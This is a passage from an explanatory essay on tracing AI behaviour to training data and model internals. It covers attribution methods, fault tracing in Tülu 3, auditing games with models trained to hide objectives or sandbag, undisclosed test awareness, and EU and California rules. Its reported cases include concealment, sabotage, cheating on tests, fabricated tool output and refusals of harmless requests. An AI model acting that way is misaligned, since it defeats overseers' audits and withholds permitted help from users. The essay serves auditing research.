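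But the same results suggest that forecasting will work least well where developers need it most. Of the datasets whose side effects all three AI forecasters missed, only 53 percent affected all five models, compared with 84 percent of those the forecasters predicted correctly. Some datasets did not produce the same side effect when the researchers trained the same model on them again. Larger forecasting models were not reliably better than smaller ones. A forecaster given only the data will also miss any side effect that depends on the LoRA rank or the standing instruction.

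Developers may not need perfect forecasts if they can limit side effects during training. Liu and colleagues added a penalty whenever training moved a student model too far towards a particular trait. In their main test, this cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the task. But a developer has to choose which trait to watch, so the penalty would have helped with the business data only if someone at Anthropic had already thought to watch for dishonesty.

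If a forecaster eventually became very reliable, the lender could give it the 5,000 replies, learn that they would make the chatbot less truthful, and remove the ones responsible. By Woodward's standard, the forecasts would explain something, because the lender could use them to find out what would happen with any other selection of replies. The lender would know much more than one that had tried 300 mixtures and found one that worked. But if the forecaster were itself a large language model, nobody could give an intelligible account of how it reached its predictions. The lender would be relying on the forecaster's track record, which would be weakest for side effects unlike any that researchers had seen before.

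## Whether an output can be traced back to training data

Anthropic traced the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7 to a whole dataset. If tracing also worked for single outputs, the lender could tell the woman it refused which of its 400,000 old loans had raised her score to 11 percent. A process explanation would then account for individual outputs as well as for the kind of network that training produced.

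Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples are responsible for an output. They all compare the actual model with the one that different training data would have produced.

### Three ways to measure an example's effect

The most direct method is to leave an example out and train again. For example, a model that always predicts the same number, chosen to minimize average squared loss on its training data, will predict the mean. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Without the 9 it predicts 3, so removing the 9 changes the prediction by −2. Researchers treat such results as the ground truth when they check other methods. But the lender would have to train its network 400,000 more times to do this for every loan.

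Influence functions avoid retraining. They give each example a weight of 1 and ask how the output would respond if someone reduced one example's weight very slightly. They then assume that the output keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the standard formula. With a factor of 1/*n* for removing one of *n* examples, the estimated change in an output *f* is

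$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The last term, ∇ℓ*i*, is the slope of the loss on example *i* and measures how hard that example pulls on each of the network's weights. *H* is a table of how the average loss curves as those weights change. Where the loss curves sharply, the same pull moves the weights less, so multiplying by the inverse of *H* converts the pull into a change in the weights. The first term, ∇*f*, converts that change into a change in the output.

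In the toy model, the only weight is the prediction itself. The loss on the 9 is (5 − 9)², which has a slope of 2 × (5 − 9), or −8. The curvature is 2, and ∇*f* is 1. The estimate is therefore ⅓ × (−8/2), or −4/3, while the true change is −2.

The two differ because the real response is not a straight line. If the 9 has weight *w*, the model predicts

$$\frac{2 + 4 + 9w}{2 + w}$$

At *w* = 1 this changes at a rate of 4/3, and the influence function uses that rate all the way to *w* = 0. But as the weight on the 9 falls, so does the total weight, so each further reduction has a larger effect, and the rate reaches 3 at *w* = 0. The error is large only because the dataset is tiny. The true change is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, a factor of 1.5 for three numbers and almost exactly 1 for 400,000.

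The errors are worse for deep networks. For the lender's 52,200 weights, *H* would have 2.7 billion entries and may have no inverse, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the average loss.

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn the effects from many real training runs. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, record an output from each, and use regression to predict it from which examples were included:

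$$f(S) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i x_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if example *i* is in the subset *S* and 0 if not, and βᵢ is its estimated effect. In the toy case, training on each pair of numbers gives predictions of 3, 5.5 and 6.5. With β₀ set to 0, effects of 1 for the 2, 2 for the 4 and 4.5 for the 9 fit all three results exactly. So swapping the 9 for the 4 lowers the prediction by 2.5. But these effects hold only for training sets of two. Adding all three effects gives 7.5, while training on all three numbers gives a prediction of 5.

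### One network or the average of many

"What did this loan do to her score?" can mean two things. One is how the woman's score would change on average if the lender dropped the loan and trained many new networks with fresh seeds. The other is what score network A, which refused her, would have given her if the loan had counted for nothing and the rest of that training run had stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so a loan that happened to come near the end of A's run might change her score from A a great deal but change her average score very little.

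Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the difference limits attribution. If an attribution method predicts f̂ and a newly trained network gives *f*, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data alone. If the woman's score typically varied by two percentage points from seed to seed, a prediction based on even a perfect account of the data would typically be off by two points for a new network.

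Ilyas and Engstrom remove this second term by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They also set an example's weight to 0 instead of deleting it, so that every other example keeps its place. With this method, the lender could isolate the effect of its 2020 loans, which it could not do by rerunning seed 42 without them. Someone who has the answers for single networks can also average them over many seeds to learn about the recipe, but cannot work out from an average what happened in network A.

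### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually grade attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random portion of the training data, say 1 percent, retrain, and measure how an output changes, then repeat this with many other random portions. The score is the rank correlation between the actual results and those the method predicted. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

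Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate the exact influence that other methods approximate. For a small image network with 1 percent of the data removed, it scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, because its straight-line assumption became less accurate. It also requires training that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training procedures do not.

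MAGIC's main drawback is that tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The lender's network is small enough that the lender could probably do this whenever a refused applicant complained, but a chatbot developer could not repeat months of training several times to explain one answer.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share the computation across many outputs. One backward pass through training can measure a combination of outputs, so they measured a limited number of combinations and estimated the individual influences from the results. They tested this on an image network with 10 million weights and on fine-tuning a 92-million-weight language model with 2,048 examples. The table shows the scores for 500 outputs with 1 percent of the data removed.

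| Backward passes through training | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact, one per output) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The estimates that need less compute outperformed the alternatives at the same compute budget in these tests, but they still get the ranking wrong too often for a lender to rely on them in a dispute. Researchers have shown near-perfect attribution only for small models or for a short last stage of training.

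Researchers can't easily check the estimates for larger models. Heo and colleagues compared theirs with real retraining for GPT-2, an early language model, but found that this took too much compute for models of 1 to 32 billion weights. For those models, they instead measured how closely their estimates agreed with EK-FAC, an older approximation of the influence function. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC tended to predict the results of retraining better, so the comparison has some value. But MAGIC far outperformed EK-FAC, so EK-FAC is a doubtful standard for explaining how training data affected one particular model.

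Storage is now much less of an obstacle. For a 32-billion-weight model, Heo and colleagues compressed the data stored for each training example from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. This took a quarter of a second per example on one processor. At that speed, a developer could process a million fine-tuning examples in about three days and reuse the results for every later query.

### Planted facts and matching text

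Another way to test attribution is to plant information whose source is known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. They then asked the model about each fact and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents stating that fact above other documents.

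TRAK, a popular method, found about 90 percent of the sources when one document stated each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent with the same change. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the question, TRAK found almost none of the sources. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, did well throughout by looking for shared words. Yu and colleagues caution that their invented names made matching words unusually easy.

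Part of the trouble was the usual measure of loss. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the slope of the usual loss is (1 − *p*) times the slope of an alternative, the negative log-odds. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 99 percent, the usual slope is a hundredth of the alternative. The words stating a fact therefore count less in the estimate the better the model has learned it. When the researchers switched to the alternative and counted only the few highest-scoring tokens in each document, six methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the sources.

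The new measure also helped in a retraining test on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest had lowered the model's accuracy by 8 percent, while removing those ranked highest with the new measure lowered it by 40 percent. So some of the poor results come from fixable flaws, but Yu and colleagues still urge caution about using current methods in high-stakes settings such as copyright.

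Matching an output's words against the training data takes little compute and can help find where a chatbot got a specific fact. It is less reliable when someone asks in different words. *DataDignity* (2026) reports that, in tests on nine language models, the best method placed the source document in its top ten 77 percent of the time for plain queries and 44 percent when the wording was disguised. Resemblance also does not prove influence, because a document may repeat an answer word for word even though the model would have given the same answer without it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that generated text may also combine facts, style and structure that match no single training example.

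### Chunky post-training

Attribution may be more useful for a recurring fault than for a single output. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a certain behaviour. The chunks also contain accidental patterns. If the questions in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for instance, a model may learn to answer any formal question with code.

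The researchers first searched for such faults in leading models of the time. Their tool, SURF, has a language model write prompts that combine features such as "the query is in Russian". Another model scores the responses for a chosen fault, and SURF then more often tries the features that produced the worst responses. SURF needs no access to the weights or the training data.

Some of the results were bizarre. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny and rainy days into a computer program, apparently because the list used the word "if" several times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless coding request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

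For each model and fault, the researchers judged the 75 prompts and responses that the search finally selected. The table gives the percentage that showed the fault, for five of the seven models.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
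| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These figures do not show how often the faults occur in ordinary use, because SURF searches for prompts that cause them. But when the researchers reworded the worst prompts and sampled many responses, most faults still appeared in tens of percent of cases. Adding Anthropic's published standing instructions for Claude greatly reduced the failures.

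To find the causes, Murray and colleagues turned to Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, because Ai2 has published all of its training data. Their second tool, TURF, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every question and ten of every answer in the 940,000 fine-tuning examples. TURF sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups.
2. Given a faulty response, a language model picks out the feature most responsible for the fault, such as unnecessary code.
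3. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that best match this feature, and counts which groups the corresponding questions belong to.
4. The feature of the user's question that belongs to the most common group is the suspected trigger.

When Tülu 3 answered formal questions with code, TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches had very formally worded questions. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85 percent of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. Only 220 examples taught it who made it, and 212 of the 1,000 matches involved questions about a model's creator.

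Another fault affected test results. In one mathematics dataset, 23 percent of the questions used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other mathematics sets. In 65 percent of the dataset's answers, the assistant used mathematical software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 tried to use the software 50 percent more often, made up the software's output, and got fewer questions right.

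Matches like these show only that a feature and a behaviour occur together in the data. To test whether the data caused a fault, the researchers changed the data and trained again. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model then also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing examples of rejection made new models less likely to deny true claims, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. Leaving out the much larger dataset that contained the 250 examples also reduced the denials, so the fault did not depend on those 250 alone.

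Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 training examples. New models trained on the data with the phrase removed never used it.

These removal tests are strong evidence that the data caused the two faults. But Murray and colleagues traced faults only to the fine-tuning examples and did not repeat the full reinforcement learning stage after changing the data. In the released models, later training sometimes strengthened a pattern and sometimes weakened it, and they found no simple way to predict which.

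### What a traced output explains

By Woodward's standard, accurate attribution is an explanation, because it shows how an output would have changed with different data. But people often want a different explanation. Suppose the lender uses MAGIC and gives the refused woman a list of the 20 old loans that raised her score most. If 15 of those borrowers had recently changed jobs, she might guess that her four months of employment counted against her, and then notice that her file should list four years. But if those borrowers also had high card balances, the list would not show which similarity affected her score. The lender might also be unable to share other customers' records with her.

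The 250 examples about inventions have the same limitation. They are all correct, and anyone who read them would think they taught the model to reject false claims. But Tülu 3 had also learned to reject questions phrased in a certain way, which even a perfect list of influential examples would not have revealed. The researchers found this by asking the model about true inventions, then confirmed the cause by varying the data. TURF goes further than a list because it proposes a rule about which feature triggers the behaviour. That rule is a rough explanation of the model, and someone has to test it on the model.

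Influence may also be spread across too many examples for a list of them to help. The woman's score was three percentage points above the lender's limit. If even the most influential loan had raised it by only 0.01 points, the lender would have to remove at least 300 loans to reverse the decision. No single example taught Tülu 3 its closing phrase, and in subliminal learning the effects of single examples were almost impossible to pick out. In such cases, it makes more sense to trace behaviour to a whole dataset, as Anthropic did with its business data. A developer can use this to decide what to remove, but the woman learns only something general about the lender's old loans.

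Few outsiders can do any of this, because few developers publish their data. Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's denials to particular examples, but not Haiku's arithmetic errors. They asked Haiku whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?", and they found no clear pattern in the wording. Whether a developer must ever give outsiders access to such data is a legal question. Without that access, a lender that fine-tunes a purchased chatbot could trace a fault to its own 5,000 replies, but not to the vendor's earlier training data.

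## Whether looking inside finds what control of training misses

An outsider who cannot see a developer's training data may still be able to study the finished model, and looking inside it might also reveal things that the developer's records leave out. To test this, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour they have chosen, then ask investigators to find it. They call this kind of model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

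### A concealed objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind by training a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how this objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. One of the auditors' techniques was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept.

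People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, were both key to finding the objective. In one example, an agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

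This is good evidence that auditors benefit from having both the training data and the model's internals. But Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to score them, and the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not.

In 2026 Anthropic tried the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes in plain English a model's internal activity at a given point. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, without any training data, agents with this tool found the objective in 12 percent of runs, while agents that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. So looking inside can sometimes make up for missing training data, though an auditor with only one such run would probably have missed the objective.

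### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, since a single model is a small sample. For each of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests, they trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

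An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and got ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58 percent without examining the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied text fragments, which the target continued outside the usual chat format.

The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with internal tools scored three to four points lower than agents with chat alone.

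Some behaviours were easier to find with one kind of tool. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, it succeeded in 14 of 16. But with two of the tools that used only prompting, it succeeded in 15.

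Another target responded to Anthropic researchers only with praise and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent with this target. On one version of the target, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it had the target write the user's side of the conversation, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. In effect, the agent recovered part of the training data by getting the target to imitate it.

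Agents also failed to follow up on useful evidence. When a target cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might have used the same tools better.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

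Internal tools may have done badly on some of these models only because the models showed their behaviour less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven recipes to train each quirk and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

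The success of the internal tools still varied widely. A quirk was usually hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original preference tuning, which is similar to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. It was also hard to find in "student" models trained on the outputs of a model with the quirk. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in the students. The rate was 5.6 percent in students of models made by preference tuning.

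In these results, knowing how a model was made is little help in deciding which internal tool to trust, because the ranking of the training recipes changed from one quirk to another and sometimes from one base model to another. Mixing in unrelated data, which one would expect to hide a quirk, lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Retraining with the examples in a different order had little effect, so chance probably does not explain these differences.

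Most of the better results also came from comparing the model with an earlier version that didn't have the quirk, which auditors of a commercial model may not have. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, and larger models or more serious behaviours might give different results.

### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ask in *Pando* whether tools that look inside a model help someone predict its decisions, a problem close to the refused borrower's. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no from ten named facts, for instance about a car someone might buy. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

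The researchers also varied what the models said about themselves. A third learned to give true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false ones, and a third learned to give none. This matters because a tool may seem to reveal something that the model would have told anyone who asked. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose an ideal predictor has the ten decisions *D* and the model's stated reasons *V*, and then receives the tool's output *W*. Its accuracy on a new case *X*, where the model's answer is *Y*, rises by at most

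$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where *I* measures how much the tool reveals about the answer beyond what the predictor already has. If *I* is 0.02, in natural-log units, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already stated its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

The table gives the percentage of decisions the agent predicted correctly. Guessing would score about 50.

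| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact pushed the model towards yes or no. It and a simpler related method were the only internal tools that reliably helped. They added three to five points when the model gave no reasons or false ones. Relevance patching added about ten points when the agent had seen only three decisions. For rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent.

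Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activity into the words it would predict at that point, and its scores depended mostly on which fact was being tested, whether or not the model used it. A tool can therefore detect information that is really in the model but has no bearing on its decision. Rudin's objection that an explanation can misdescribe the model applies to such readings too.

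In the puzzle, the researchers wrote each rule and labelled 100,000 examples with it, so anyone who could read their training records would know the answer. The same is true of the planted objective and the 56 hidden behaviours. These experiments show how well people can look inside a model when someone withholds those records, as a secretive developer might. They are weaker evidence about the case that most worries defenders of interpretability, in which training produces something that nobody planned and the records do not mention.

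### Damaged test models and unplanned behaviour

The test models may also differ from real ones in ways that make the tools look worse. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many of Pando's models had lost some general abilities. Those trained to give no reasons scored 85.7 percent as well as the original model on a test of ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. The researchers retrained 80 of the models by preference tuning with the same hidden rules, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some of the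 poor results reflect clumsy training of the test models.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen, who helped to develop activation oracles, and Marks both worked on the study. The researchers ran models on real users' prompts and had an AI agent look for surprising responses. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks a random number, saying the result would be between 2 and 9 when the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. The agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

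The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three made it more accurate for either of the two main models they studied. The tools didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either, and having another AI agent try to improve the instructions overnight made no difference.

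The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour, so by Woodward's standard it almost never explained the behaviour.

This is a narrow test, though. The predictor could only read the model's activity, while many researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for causes by altering it. Someone who reads the conversation can also often guess which words mattered, but a concealed objective may leave no sign in any one conversation. For ordinary faults like Gemma's, the best explanation came from changing the prompt and counting the results, which requires neither the weights nor the training data.

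### Reading a model's activity to choose its data

Internal methods may be more useful to the people who control training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict what a dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. They run each training example through the untrained model (the model as it is before this round of training), record the internal activity at the last token, and average the results to get a summary *h*. Then they ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of the summary to its activity *a*:

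$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h, \qquad h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

If the model now names pandas more often, the researchers predict that training on the data will have the same effect. The method took about 450 seconds of computing time for one model, while training that model on the panda data took 2,519 seconds.

The researchers tested this on the kind of data that causes subliminal learning. For a model with 32 billion weights, searching the data for keywords and having a language model judge its meaning both predicted that 0 percent of answers would name pandas. The internal method predicted 23.2 percent, and the actual figure after training was 63.4 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the internal method, because the researchers had already removed any example that a keyword search or a judge of meaning would catch. But a developer who has screened the data carefully and wants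 to know what is left is in the same situation.

The results for a model with 14 billion weights were more mixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

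The prediction for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the one for New York was wrong altogether. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which value was best, and the choice greatly affects the prediction. In one test on Reagan, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the prediction from 17.6 percent to 0 percent. The developer must also decide which questions to ask, so the method could miss a preference that nobody thought of.

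Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to remove that last limitation. They assume that a "teacher" model with an unknown trait has written several datasets on different tasks. A developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each one and records how the weights changed. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task should change them by varying amounts. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is a table of how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

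$$S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

which favours changes that are consistent over changes that are merely large. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in one direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in another, unrelated one. The average movement is 1 in the first direction and 6 in the second, so a simple average would point mostly at the second. But the variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 and about 0.6, so the estimate points almost entirely at the consistent change.

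The developer can then exaggerate that change and see what the model starts to talk about, or remove it from the weights. In tests with animal preferences, Egan and colleagues recovered the traits without being told what to look for, and removing them had almost no effect on the tasks. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also fails if the trait is useful for the tasks. Dishonesty learned from business data, as in Claude Opus 4.7, might be such a trait.

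Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, is one example. According to The Decoder, a natural language autoencoder showed that, early in an English prompt, the model represented the user as a likely native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data included English prompts paired with answers in other languages, and they later confirmed that it did. Anthropic had full access to the data, but its researchers learned what to search for by looking inside the model. They then found the source of the fault by searching the data, which they could not have done from the model's activity alone.

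### Testing before release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can fully explain it, when most of what they know about it comes from testing its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

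Auditing is much harder when a model conceals its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors which of five models were hiding their abilities. The auditors classified only one correctly, and only two after they were also allowed to train the models, even though they had some access to the models' internals. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything, whichever tools the auditors used.

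Looking inside can still help people interpret the tests they already have. Amodei's main worry about behavioural tests was that a model might recognise them and behave well for that reason. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report that they used a tool for looking inside Opus 4.6 during its pre-release audit and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported these findings with independent methods. In a sample of real conversations, the same tool detected such a belief less than 1 percent of the time. A developer who knows which scenarios a model has recognised as tests can give those results less weight and write more convincing scenarios. The developer could not have identified those scenarios from the training record or the model's answers.

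## What the law accepts as an explanation

Laws on explaining AI mostly impose one of two duties. Developers may have to keep or publish records of how they made a model, and institutions may have to give people reasons for decisions that affect them. The hypothetical lender could have to give records to a regulator and reasons to the woman it refused.

### Records for the regulator

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to govern their training and test data properly, which includes considering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure, and what biases and gaps it contains. The lender would have to acknowledge that it has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away. The pneumonia team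 would have had to ask what its hospital records measured, which might have exposed the asthma problem.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes into use. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, how the developer trained it, and the test results. This list covers much of the record that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep, but it does not expressly include the options that developers rejected.

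The developer must keep this documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. For credit scoring, developers check their own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the system goes into use. The woman has no right to see it. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request the file through the authority that supervises the market. If she complained to an equality body, that body might be able to read the file.

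The same regulation postponed Articles 10 and 11 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into certain regulated products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses that have until December 2027. The EU said it delayed the articles because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

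A network that the lender puts into service before December 2027 will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same architecture on newer loans would count as a design change, though it could change as many people's results as a new architecture would. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

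The amendment also removes an obstacle to checking for bias. The lender deleted ethnicity from its training data, but it needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare error rates between groups, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The lender could then check whether deleting ethnicity from the training data had the effect it wanted.

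### Summaries of a chatbot's training data

Other rules cover the chatbot that the lender bought and fine-tuned on 5,000 replies. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Act's original timetable delayed the article on fines for these developers until August 2026 (European Union, *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, 2024).

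Under the European Commission's template for the public summary, developers report the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most material, and whether they used customers' data or synthetic data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It describes sources, not individual examples, so it would probably not mention anything like the 164 cases that reversed the shipping model's behaviour.

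Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has similarly required developers of generative AI for public use to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover who supplied the data, whether they contain personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes how a system performs, so if the lender offered its chatbot to Californians, it might have to publish a summary of its 5,000 replies. Neither law would require a public summary for the network that refused the woman, because it is neither general-purpose nor generative.

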